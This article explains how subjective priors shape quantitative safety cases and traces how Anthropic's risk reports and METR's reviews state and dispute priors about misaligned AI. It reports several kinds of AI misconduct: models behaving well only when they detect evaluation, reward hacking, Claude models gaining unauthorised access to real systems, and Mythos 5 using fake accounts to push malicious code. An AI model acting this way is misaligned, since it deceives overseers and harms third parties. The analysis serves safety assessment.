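# Subjective priors in quantitative safety cases: how they are stated, audited and compared

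## What is a prior in a safety case, and when does it decide the result?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer writes it ahead of a major decision, such as whether to start up a reactor or release software. Ideally, someone independent reviews it before a regulator or the company's board decides. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to the British nuclear industry, which formally adopted it in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes how it spread after a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on the older practice of building to fixed design rules. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since written safety cases into their safety policies.

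Many safety cases are purely verbal, but a quantitative one also gives a probability for the harm that remains. Estimating the chance of a future failure after a thousand clean tests takes both the test results and a starting belief about the system, called the prior. The prior hardly matters when a system fails often enough for the failures to be counted. But safety cases for dangerous systems mostly concern failures that nobody has seen yet, and for these the prior can affect the result more than anything else in the calculation.

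### Where the probabilities sit

The most visible number in a safety case is the one in its top-level claim. Buhl and colleagues sketch a case for an imaginary AI model whose developer must show that the model has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) includes a threshold in its definition of a safety case, which requires the estimated probability of a catastrophe during the deployment period to be below an acceptable level, such as 0.1%. The two figures differ by four orders of magnitude, but they also cover different events and periods.

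The argument below the top claim divides into steps, and each step can have its own probability, though Clymer and colleagues treat this as optional. This probability measures how confident someone is that the step holds, which differs from a probability inside the claim. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, explain the difference with a weather forecaster who predicts sun for tomorrow and whose predictions of sun have come true 19 times in 20. The 95% describes how reliable the forecaster is, and it would still apply if the forecast itself were a percentage.

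Confidence in a conclusion also falls quickly as the argument adds steps. Barrett and colleagues took a seven-component fragment of an argument that an AI model could not help with cyberattacks. To reach 95% confidence in the fragment's conclusion, they needed 99.3% confidence in every component. If confidence in each component were 95%, multiplying the seven together would give about 70%. This calculation assumes that the conclusion needs all seven components and that the doubts about them are independent, so an argument with several separate routes to the same conclusion could give higher confidence.

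Failure rates of particular parts enter a safety case at its lowest level, as evidence. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller et al., 2025) describes how BMW assessed its first "eyes-off" driving system, which takes over in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The framework uses estimates of how often each sensor misses an obstacle to calculate a risk for the whole car. For AI systems generally, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists Bayesian estimates of the likelihood of harm as one recognised type of evidence.

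A Bayesian calculation in a safety case has to start from a prior, the probability assigned before new observations are taken into account. *CENTRY* (2026), a scheme for monitoring the risk of an AI system while it runs, starts with separate priors for the datasets, the hardware and the model, and revises them as observations come in.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The prior is the probability assigned before taking the evidence in question into account. The likelihood is how probable that evidence is under each possible state of the system. Combining them gives the posterior, the probability after the evidence. For two rival hypotheses, say "this model is dangerous" and "this model is safe", the rule is short:

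posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. Suppose a reviewer gives a model a 1% chance of being dangerous, which is odds of 1 to 99. A safe model would pass a certain test 99% of the time and a dangerous one 10% of the time. If the model passes, the likelihood ratio is 0.10/0.99, or about a tenth, so the odds drop to about 1 to 980 and the probability to 0.1%. A second reviewer who agrees on the likelihood ratio but starts at 50% ends at 9%.

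### Updating a failure probability

A failure probability, the chance that the system fails on one test or one use, can take any value between 0 and 1. The prior is therefore a whole distribution, a statement of how plausible each value is. The usual choice is the beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), whose two positive numbers set its shape and whose mean is a/(a+b). Its density is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1−p)^(b−1), where p is the failure probability. The likelihood of f failures in n tests is proportional to p^f × (1−p)^(n−f). Multiply the two and the exponents add up, so the posterior is another beta distribution:

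Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a+f, b+n−f)

The posterior mean is (a+f)/(a+b+n). The rule assumes that p stays the same from test to test and that one result does not affect the next.

A system that has passed 1,000 tests without a failure could be assessed with three different priors for its failure probability, p. The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every value of p as equally plausible. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), is also meant to add as little information as possible, and the justification for both is disputed. Someone who already expects about one failure in 10,000 tests could use Beta(1, 9999).

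| Prior | Mean before the tests | Mean after 1,000 clean tests | 95% sure that p is below | Chance that p is below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 10% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.0005 | 0.0019 | 35% |
| Beta(1, 9999) | 0.0001 | 0.00009 | 0.00027 | 67% |

The first two rows differ by a factor of two, even though both priors are supposed to carry almost no information. In the last row, the tests barely changed the mean, which fell from 0.0001 to 0.00009, and the chance that p is below 1 in 10,000 rose only from 63% to 67%. A safety case that reported only "1,000 tests without failure; estimated failure probability 0.00009" would be arithmetically correct, but readers couldn't tell from it that nearly all of the estimate came from the prior.

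Effective sample size expresses a prior's influence as an equivalent number of observations. *Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes* (Neuenschwander, Weber and colleagues, 2019), a paper on clinical trials, gives it as a+b for a Beta(a, b) prior. The uniform prior is equivalent to two tests, the Jeffreys prior to one, and Beta(1, 9999) to 10,000, ten times the number actually run in the example. The textbook *An Introduction to Inductive Statistical Inference* (2018) writes the posterior mean as a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed failure rate, with weights proportional to a+b and n. In the example, the prior mean gets a weight of 10/11 and the observed failure rate 1/11.

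Outside the simplest cases, different definitions of a prior's effective sample size give different answers. For one bell-shaped prior with heavy tails, Neuenschwander and colleagues computed sizes of 33, 67 and 133 by different methods. The method they prefer compares the curvature of the prior with the information in one observation. For a prior like Beta(1, 9999), it gives 1 when calculated on the failure probability, but a+b, here 10,000, when calculated on the log-odds. For beta priors, a+b is the sensible size to quote.

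With enough data, people who start with very different priors reach similar estimates. After 100 failures in 100,000 tests, the three priors give means of 0.00101, 0.00100 and 0.00092, a difference that would change few decisions. Without failures, the estimates agree less closely. The posterior mean is then a/(a+b+n). A large n makes b negligible, but the mean stays roughly proportional to a. The Jeffreys estimate is therefore about half the uniform one, whether there have been a thousand failure-free tests or a million. That factor of two is small compared with the other uncertainties in most safety cases.

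### How many clean tests a very low failure rate takes

If the prior is uniform, then after n tests without a failure, the probability that the failure probability is above x is (1−x)^(n+1). Setting this to 5% gives n of roughly 3/x. So 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 tests without a failure, and 95% confidence that it is below 1 in a million requires about 3 million.

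Industrial standards contain the same arithmetic. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reproduce a table from IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics and software. For the band of failure probabilities that starts at 1 in 10,000, the standard requires 30,000 failure-free demands at 95% confidence and 46,000 at 99%. For equipment that runs continuously, the strictest band requires three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. Demonstrating Buhl and colleagues' illustrative limit of one in ten million per year would take 30 million years of operation without the event.

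A stronger prior reduces the number of clean tests needed by exactly the number it stands in for. Someone who starts from Beta(1, 9999) needs about 20,000 clean tests for the 1 in 10,000 claim instead of 30,000. Whether this reduction is legitimate depends entirely on the basis for letting the prior stand in for the other 10,000.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, showed that when testing falls far short of a reliability requirement, an observer can conclude that a system meets it only by having believed in the system beforehand. They modelled the time until a program next fails, with a constant but unknown failure rate. For an observer with no prior information, a failure-free period gives only a 50:50 chance of another period as long. They then required a median time to failure of a million hours, meaning a 50% chance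 of running that long without failure, and looked for priors that would let an observer conclude that the program met this requirement after 1,000 hours of failure-free testing. The least optimistic one they examined already gave the program a 45.8% chance of running a million hours without failure, which the testing raised to 50%. Other priors that worked started even closer to 50%.

Dropping Bayesian methods does not help, because the problem is a shortage of evidence. Classical confidence bounds use no prior, and Littlewood and Strigini note that these bounds generally agree with the Bayesian figures to within an order of magnitude unless the prior is extremely strong.

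Engineers can get round part of this problem by testing components and calculating the risk of the whole system. Werling and colleagues give an example with three sensors, where the car brakes if at least two detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 times. (The numbers are illustrative, not BMW's own results.) Uniform priors give failure probabilities of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the sensors fail independently, the chance that at least two miss the same pedestrian is about 1.1 in 100,000. Testing only the whole car would take about 100,000 stops without a failure to support the same estimate. Jeffreys priors give about 0.6 in 100,000, so switching between two supposedly neutral priors roughly halves the answer here too.

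The saving depends on the assumption that the sensors miss independently. Werling and colleagues defend this assumption by using different kinds of sensor and training them on separate data. But it remains a belief about the design, because joint misses are too rare for 1,000 encounters to provide much of a check. Littlewood and Strigini cite discouraging evidence from software experiments. When separate teams wrote versions of the same program, the versions failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

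Cheap computing has made it easier to run large numbers of tests than it was in 1993. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accepted this when they returned to the question in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, but added that the doubt is then about the test set-up, including whether the simulator is faithful and whether the program that marks the results can recognise a failure. The same applies to AI. A developer can run millions of automated tests on a language model, which nobody can do with a reactor, but it is hard to show that the tests resemble the situations the model will meet in use.

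Daniels and Tudor go further and reject the whole approach for most software, because a program's failure probability does not stay constant. Their example is a program with a counter that overflows at 65,536, so it passes 65,535 tests and is certain to fail the next one. Another program mishandles 29 February and runs correctly for 35,040 hours before that date arrives. These are fair objections to assuming that the formula always holds, though the examples rely on testing that misses a condition real use will reach. This is normal for a general-purpose AI model, which takes open-ended requests from many users, so the test counts above are best read as minimums.

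### When the tests cannot tell danger from safety

More testing helps only if a dangerous system would behave differently from a safe one under test. If both would produce the same results, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the posterior equals the prior, however many tests are run.

This limit matters in practice for AI because a model may pick up on signs that it is being tested. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) defines two hypotheses about a model's underlying aims as equivalent under a test regime if they give every possible set of test results the same probability, even though they may lead to quite different behaviour elsewhere. If a model's behaviour can depend on cues that accompany testing, compliance in the tests shows only that it belongs to the class of models that comply under those conditions. To show that such a model can exist, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned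 a small one, Llama-3.2-3B, using only ordinary supervised training. It complied when the prompt contained explicit signs of evaluation and diverged when a prompt with the same intent lacked them. This constructed example doesn't show how common such behaviour is in deployed models.

Santos-Grueiro does not conclude that behavioural tests are useless, and the odds form of Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how much they help when a dangerous model may or may not recognise them. Suppose the reviewer with the 1% prior thinks a dangerous model has a 90% chance of recognising tests and behaving in them exactly like a safe model. A long series of passes rules out only the other 10%, so the likelihood ratio settles at 0.9 and the probability of danger at about 0.9%. More passes will not lower it further. For that, the reviewer needs a different sort of evidence, such as an examination of the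 model's internal workings, or a lower prior to begin with.

The beta calculation does not account for this because it treats tests as a fair sample of use, so the same passed tests keep lowering its failure probability. A safety case can therefore contain both a correct, reassuring failure rate and a probability of hidden danger that has barely moved from its prior.

### In what sense a prior is subjective

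Littlewood and Strigini state the Bayesian view that probabilities represent the strength of an observer's belief. A prior is subjective in that it reflects a particular person's information and judgement, so two people can hold different priors without either having made a mistake. Bayesians have long disagreed about how far reason alone narrows the choice, and the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry *Bayesian Epistemology* lists this "problem of the priors" among their disagreements.

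Subjective priors are still open to criticism. Littlewood and Strigini insist that very strong priors need a scientific foundation, and they suggest sources such as experience with similar software or the record of the development method. They doubted that the record of most software methods could support much. Feakins and colleagues criticize safety cases for frontier AI for concentrating on tests at release and neglecting decisions made during development. If they are right, the priors are weaker too, because the development history is one of the few possible sources of a well-founded prior.

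Suppose a developer ran about 10,000 tests on the previous version of a system, saw no failures, and regards the new version as essentially the same product. Beta(1, 9999) is then a natural prior. A reviewer thinks the new version is too different for the old tests to count, so starts from the uniform prior. Both then see 1,000 clean tests of the new version. The developer reports a failure probability of 0.00009 and the reviewer reports 0.001, about eleven times as high. If the limit is 1 in 5,000, the system passes on the developer's figure but fails on the reviewer's.

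The developer and the reviewer disagree about how much a test of the old version reveals about the new one. Drug researchers face the same question when they reuse placebo groups from earlier trials. Neuenschwander and colleagues hold that the earlier patients must count as fewer than their actual number, because trials differ in ways that nobody fully knows. If the developer and the reviewer agreed to count every ten old tests as one, the estimate would be 0.0005, and the system would still fail.

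## How do AI developers state their priors today?

A developer that has tested one version of a system must decide how much the results count towards the next version. Anthropic has addressed this question in a series of risk reports since 2025. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, gives a particularly explicit answer. The first claim in the report's argument has the heading "Prior expectations".

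Sabotage here means that an AI model uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely, for example by distorting safety research. Anthropic rated this risk "very low but not negligible". Most of the argument concerns "dangerous coherent misaligned goals", which are aims that could lead to catastrophic sabotage and that the model pursues consistently across many kinds of task. Anthropic makes three claims about them:

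1. Any model that it trains by its current standard practices in the near future is relatively unlikely to have such goals.
2. Its alignment assessment, which combined simulated scenarios, outside tests, monitoring and examination of the model's internal workings, found no evidence of them in Claude Opus 4.6.
3. Claude Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be capable of hiding them from such an assessment.

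These claims correspond closely to the parts of Bayes' rule. The first is a prior and the second is an observation. The third is about how improbable that observation would be if the model were dangerous, which largely determines the likelihood ratio. Anthropic doesn't do the calculation or attach a probability to "relatively unlikely", but it does say that none of the three claims would be enough alone.

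### What the prior rests on

Anthropic's prior for Claude Opus 4.6 starts from experience with Claude Opus 4.5, which customers had used widely, sometimes for fairly high-stakes work. Anthropic saw no warning signs that Opus 4.5 was pursuing misaligned goals, and argues that some would probably have appeared if it had been. Opus 4.6 resembles Opus 4.5 in training and capabilities, so Anthropic concludes that the new model is very unlikely to have such goals either.

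Anthropic says this argument works only when a similar and not much weaker model already has a clean record in use, so it can't be used to clear all future models in advance. The argument could also fail if someone corrupted the training data between versions, or if a model behaved well for months because getting caught was too risky. Anthropic thinks the second case is very unlikely without earlier, clumsier failures.

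The strength of the clean record as evidence depends on how likely a dangerous predecessor would have been to produce warning signs. Suppose a reader starts with a 20% probability that Opus 4.5 had dangerous goals, and assumes that a safe model never produces warning signs. If a dangerous model would produce them 90% of the time, the clean record cuts the probability to about 2%. If it would produce them only 30% of the time, the probability is still about 15%. Anthropic gives no figure for the starting probability, the detection rate or the discount for differences between the two models. Two readers who accept the whole argument could therefore carry forward priors that differ by a factor of six.

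The same detection rate also matters to the third claim. If Claude models are better at hiding their aims than Anthropic believes, the clean record of Opus 4.5 and the clean assessment of Opus 4.6 are both weaker evidence. When Barrett and colleagues multiplied confidence across the steps of an argument, they assumed that the doubts about each step were independent, which is clearly not the case here.

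Anthropic next cites the incentives in training as support. Claude models learn partly through reinforcement learning, in which a scoring rule rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Tasks that rewarded gaining power over the outside world could teach a model to seek it, but Anthropic considers its own tasks too narrow to do this to a significant degree. It had no precise definition of "narrow", so it gave Claude Opus 4.5 the training code and asked it to grade each training environment from 0 (no concern) to 100 (highly concerning). No environment scored above 18, though the grader failed to run on a small minority. These scores are the closest thing to a quantified prior in this part of the report, but they come from a language model, and Anthropic has to assume that this same model is trustworthy.

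Anthropic considers reward hacking a more likely route to dangerous goals. A model learns to exploit flaws in the scoring rule, and the habit can then generalise into something worse. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 reward-hacked at about the same rate as earlier models despite far more reinforcement learning, except that over-eager behaviour increased moderately when it operated graphical interfaces. Anthropic also trained the model towards traits such as honesty and warmth, and cites the alignment assessment as evidence that this training largely worked.

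Some of this is not strictly a prior, because the reward-hacking rate and the alignment assessment are observations of Opus 4.6 itself. If they lower the prior and also count as evidence under the second claim, they are counted twice. A reviewer who starts at 1% and gives a passed test a likelihood ratio of about a tenth would reach 0.1% by counting the pass once, but 0.01% by counting it twice. It is hard to tell whether a verbal argument has this problem.

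The remaining support comes from experiments in which Anthropic's researchers deliberately tried to create misaligned models. Small changes to the normal training process did not readily produce coherent or subtle misalignment. One model behaved unacceptably in some settings but inconsistently across them. Others, trained to lie about certain information, readily admitted it when questioned. In another experiment, the researchers instilled a hidden objective through heavy-handed training, then needed intensive further training to stop the model from confessing it. Most of these experiments used weaker models, from Claude Haiku 3.5 to Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic claims only that they provide "some evidence".

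### How the prior changed from report to report

Anthropic had tried out this kind of report the year before. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluded that the company's deployed models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk. According to the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic also applied this conclusion to future models within a specified scope. The conclusion is a prior when it is applied to a model that nobody has tested yet.

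Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) kept the "Prior expectations" claim and its three supports, and also rated three other risks alongside sabotage. It rated one of these, the use of AI to develop novel chemical or biological weapons, as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". This wording separates the level of risk from Anthropic's confidence in the estimate, much as a beta distribution has both a mean and a spread. Most of the other ratings don't make that distinction.

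Anthropic weakened its prior in April. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) covered Claude Mythos Preview, a bigger step up in capability than previous releases. Under "Background expectations", Anthropic wrote that it therefore gave less weight to the argument from continuity with older models. It also said that the model's greater capability significantly limited its confidence in the experiments on deliberately misaligned models. Both changes are discounts like those drug researchers apply to earlier trials, but Anthropic did not say how large they were.

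The April update also listed possible sources of misalignment. Training might reward bad behaviour directly, or reward something mild that generalises into something worse. Anthropic would expect to find signs of both in the training environments or data. Bad behaviour might also survive from the model's initial training on text, or arise by accident from examples that each look harmless. A model might also deliberately produce innocent-looking data while concealing its aims. Developers could build a numerical prior from such a list by assigning a probability to each source, but Anthropic gave no figures.

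Most of the material on training incentives moved out of the prior and into a section on training monitoring. This is fine, because a fact can go into the prior or the evidence without changing the posterior, as long as it counts only once. But a reader can't compare the February and April priors just by comparing the two prior sections.

| Report | Main models | Treatment of the prior | Misalignment rating |
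|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 pilot | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Conclusion extended to some future models | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 reports | Claude Opus 4.6 | "Prior expectations", with three supports | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 update | Claude Mythos Preview | "Background expectations", with less weight on continuity | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
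| August 2026 report | Claude Mythos 5 and the internal "Model 2" | A separate verbal rating for each support | Low |

Later discoveries complicated the claim that older models had shown no warning signs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real third-party systems during cybersecurity tests. One of them, from January 2026, involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic missed it in a first search of about 141,000 transcripts and found it only in August. The record of Opus 4.6 that Anthropic relied on in April was therefore incomplete.

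The incidents are not clear evidence of coherent misaligned goals, because the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, when a misconfiguration had in fact connected it to the open internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar or worse severity, which makes the record more informative than it was in April. Still, the strength of "we saw no warning signs" as evidence depends on how thorough the search was, so a numerical prior would need an estimate of how much that search could miss.

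### How the August 2026 report divides the risk

In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The company cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic added that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low".

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August also has a more formal structure than its predecessors. Anthropic first separates out deliberately engineered misalignment and harm by routes outside the eight it examined, arguing that the risk from each is low. It then divides the remaining risk by type of misalignment, which may be already known, unknown and pervasive, or unknown and context-dependent. Pervasive misalignment affects the model's behaviour across a wide range of situations, while context-dependent misalignment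 appears only in particular ones. For each type, the risk is roughly the chance that the misalignment exists, multiplied by the harm it would do if nothing stopped it and by the chance that the safeguards fail.

| Type of misalignment | Before safeguards | Would safeguards prevent catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
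| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Expected harm is low | Likely |

The prior matters most in the middle row. Anthropic is not very confident that its safeguards would stop a pervasively misaligned model, so the low overall rating relies on such a model being very unlikely. Four arguments support that claim. Experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment each make severe pervasive misalignment "unlikely". The experiments with deliberately harmful training and the nature of the training that the new models received each make it "somewhat unlikely".

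Three of these four arguments are the earlier supports for the prior, and the fourth, the alignment assessment, is the new evidence. Readers can now see that Anthropic trusts experience more than the other two supports, which the February reports did not make clear. They still can't see how four judgments of "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" combine into "very unlikely".

One way to combine the verbal ratings is to treat each as a likelihood ratio. Suppose someone starts at even odds and assigns a ratio of 1/5 to each "unlikely" argument and 1/2 to each "somewhat unlikely" one. If the arguments are independent, the odds fall to 1 in 100, or a probability of about 1%. But the arguments from experience with earlier models and from the alignment assessment both depend on another of Anthropic's claims, that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. If those two arguments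 overlap so much that they count as only one, the probability is almost 5%. Anthropic lists the possibility of stronger covert abilities among the report's limitations, but a verbal rating cannot show how much that possibility affects the result.

The ratings have a clear order, with "very low" below "low", but it is unclear how wide a range of probabilities each one covers. "Very low" must cover more than a single value, because the risk rose between February and April but kept that rating. Two reasonable readings of the labels can give very different probabilities. One reader might take "very unlikely" to mean 5% and "somewhat likely to be mitigated" to mean 60%. If every unmitigated case led to catastrophe, the probability of catastrophe would be 2%. Another reader might choose 0.1% and 80%, which gives 0.02% under the same assumption. The second result is below the 0.1% threshold that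 Clymer and colleagues used as an example, while the first is 20 times that threshold.

In a footnote to the April update, Anthropic wrote that it was concerned with actions that could cause a "very large increase" in the likelihood of major harms, such as a proportional increase of 50% or more in the likelihood of a global catastrophe. A 50% increase would raise a likelihood of 1% to 1.5%, and a likelihood of 10% to 15%. The absolute increase therefore depends on the prior likelihood of a catastrophe, which the footnote doesn't give.

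It also matters which risk a rating covers. For each category in the February risk report, Anthropic set out to assess both the risk its systems add to the risk from other developers and the risk if the whole industry had similar models and practices. A developer could rate the first risk "very low" and the second "low" without any change in its beliefs.

### What METR accepted and what it disputed

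METR has reviewed these reports from the start, though its access has varied. For the October 2025 pilot, it received both redacted and unredacted drafts. METR (2026) reviewed the Opus 4.6 sabotage report in March, again using non-public evidence, along with its own measurements of how long a software task the model could handle. It found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, but wanted more analysis in places.

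In May, METR was more critical of a different part of the February risk report, which covered the danger that AI might automate research and development and so speed up technical progress too quickly. Anthropic had rated this risk "very low". METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported that rating, and METR kept this finding when it updated the review. METR was criticising the argument, and the risk could still have been very low. A reviewer who shares the developer's prior may well agree with a conclusion even if the written case does not justify it to anyone else.

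The review of the August misalignment rating, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was shorter and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions. METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It relied less on the safeguards or alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

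Anthropic and METR therefore reached the same rating for different reasons, which could lead them to rate the next model differently. To use invented numbers, suppose one assessor thinks that a model has a 1% chance of being misaligned and that a misaligned model would have a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe. Another puts the chance of misalignment at 50% and the chance that a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe at 1%. Both arrive at a total of 0.5%. If a more capable model then raises the second assessor's 1% to 50%, that assessor's total rises to 25%, while the first assessor's stays at 0.5%. If both had reported only a rating of "low", readers would not have seen this disagreement until the more capable model arrived.

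METR's objections concern both the prior and the evidence. Its reliance on the models' limited capabilities implies that it has less prior confidence than Anthropic that training produces well-aligned models. METR was also not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk, and examples that Anthropic withheld from the public led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A lower prior for misalignment would not answer these objections about evidence, because they concern what Anthropic would have seen if something had gone wrong.

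METR also relies on prior knowledge. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to set an upper limit on the model's capabilities quickly. The model did too well for the tasks to provide one. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the results fitted a roughly steady trend from earlier models and a small amount of evidence from Anthropic supported this conclusion. This is a reasonable use of earlier cases, but the upper limit came largely from the trend and would not hold if progress suddenly sped up.

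That possibility came up again in November, when METR reviewed the August report's section on automated research with much greater access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models in use on 15 July were low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then.

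### How test awareness gives the prior more weight

All these judgements become harder when a model can detect that it is being tested (evaluation awareness), because passing a test then shifts the posterior less.

Recent Claude models often suspect that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Anthropic's own measure is lower because it counts only transcripts in which the model's internal activity links the belief that it is in a test to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives that share as 43% for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

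Neither figure is the chance that a dangerous model would hide its behaviour. A model can suspect a test and still act as it would have anyway. It might also suspect a test during real work, and so be cautious in deployment too. The relevant quantity is the difference between its behaviour in tests and in deployment. Cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of test awareness's effect on Mythos 5.2's behaviour.

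That estimate affects how many clean tests are needed as evidence that a model is safe. Suppose, pessimistically, that a dangerous model always behaves well when it suspects a test and misbehaves in half of the tests it takes for real use, while a safe model always passes. If the dangerous model suspects 43% of tests, it passes each one with probability 71.5%, and seven clean tests bring the likelihood ratio of dangerous to safe below a tenth. If it suspects 96%, it passes each one with probability 98%, and bringing the ratio below a tenth takes 114 clean tests.

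Even that assumes the model's suspicion that it is being tested varies independently from test to test. If every test with a real opportunity for harm has the same giveaway, extra tests stop helping, and reviewers who started with different priors still disagree almost as much as before.

The same problem arose over a real incident. During a UK AI Security Institute test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a software developer into accepting malicious code. Newer Claude models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagreed over whether improved training or awareness of being tested explained this, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The result is good evidence that the newer models are safer if training explains the improvement, but little evidence of how they would behave in use if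 awareness does.

Some people are comfortable relying on the prior anyway. One view, found in a post on Redwood Research's blog, is that current assessments aren't critical because models at the level of Mythos seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe "on priors". This position is coherent and may be right for those models, but it makes the safety case depend entirely on the prior. Anyone who defends a deployment decision this way should therefore give readers a much better account of that prior than a phrase like "relatively unlikely".

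### Other developers

Anthropic is unusual in labelling part of its argument as a prior, so its reports should not be taken as typical of the industry. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might operate outside their developers' control. This outside assessment doesn't show what probability each company assigned to that risk before testing.

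Cotra (2026) wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies do not generally make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly verify or falsify. Her description fits the verbal ratings above, but it is too general to show that OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta has never published a comparable prior. It does mean that outsiders have no common format in which to look for one. Outside researchers have built quantified risk models, while Anthropic's explicit statements of its priors are still verbal.

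## How are expert judgement and past cases turned into a prior?

Anthropic has stated its priors in words. A developer that wants a numerical prior can ask experts for one, take it from the record of similar systems, or combine the two. Nuclear engineers, drug researchers and climate scientists have procedures for this, and several groups have recently tried them on AI.

Expert elicitation is the structured questioning of experts. The organisers define the quantity to be estimated, brief the experts, ask for a range of values, fit a distribution to the answers, combine the experts' judgements and record their reasons. The arithmetic is easy, but every step involves a choice that can change the prior.

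### Defining the question and briefing the experts

Every expert has to estimate the same thing, but experts can interpret a question differently. In a pilot for SaferAI, a non-profit that models risks from AI, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group would be to successfully create malware with a language model's help. During the session, the experts asked how well defended the target was, how skilled the group was at using language models and how long it had, and some had been answering on different assumptions. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* dealt with this problem by discussing the wording first, and its experts revised several of the questions themselves.

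*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports a case where an ambiguous question changed the answer several-fold. Lorenz and Fritz had language models repeat a SaferAI exercise on ransomware. The briefing stated that 30% of victims pay and that those who pay hand over $550,000. The question about ransom size concerned only the victims who pay, but most of the simulated experts started from $165,000, the product of the two figures. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, the estimates moved much closer to those of human experts.

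The briefing should give every expert the same evidence, and the organisers need to keep a list of that evidence. If the evidence included the new system's own test results, the experts' answers are already a posterior, and updating them on those tests would count the tests twice.

### From answers to a distribution

Organisers usually ask for quantiles, which are values that the truth has a stated chance of falling below. Suppose an expert gives a failure probability a median of 0.001 and a 95th percentile of 0.01. Many distributions fit those two numbers. A common choice is the lognormal, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. The 95th percentile of a bell curve is 1.645 standard deviations above its middle, so the standard deviation of the logarithm is ln(10)/1.645, or 1.40. The mean is then

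0.001 × e^(1.40²/2) ≈ 0.0027

The long tail of high values makes the mean nearly three times the median. If the expert had put the 95th percentile at 0.02, the mean would be about 0.005, with the median unchanged. The mean therefore depends heavily on the 95th percentile, which is usually harder to judge than the median.

A beta distribution with the same median and 95th percentile, roughly Beta(0.44, 177), has almost the same mean, 0.0025. But after 1,000 tests without a failure, the mean is 0.00054 with the lognormal prior and 0.00037 with the beta prior, and the expert did not say which prior was right.

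"Best guess" needs a definition too. SaferAI's later studies treat a best guess as the most likely value, because that is what experts tend to report. If 0.001 is the most likely value rather than the median, the lognormal mean rises to 0.0034.

### Combining experts who disagree

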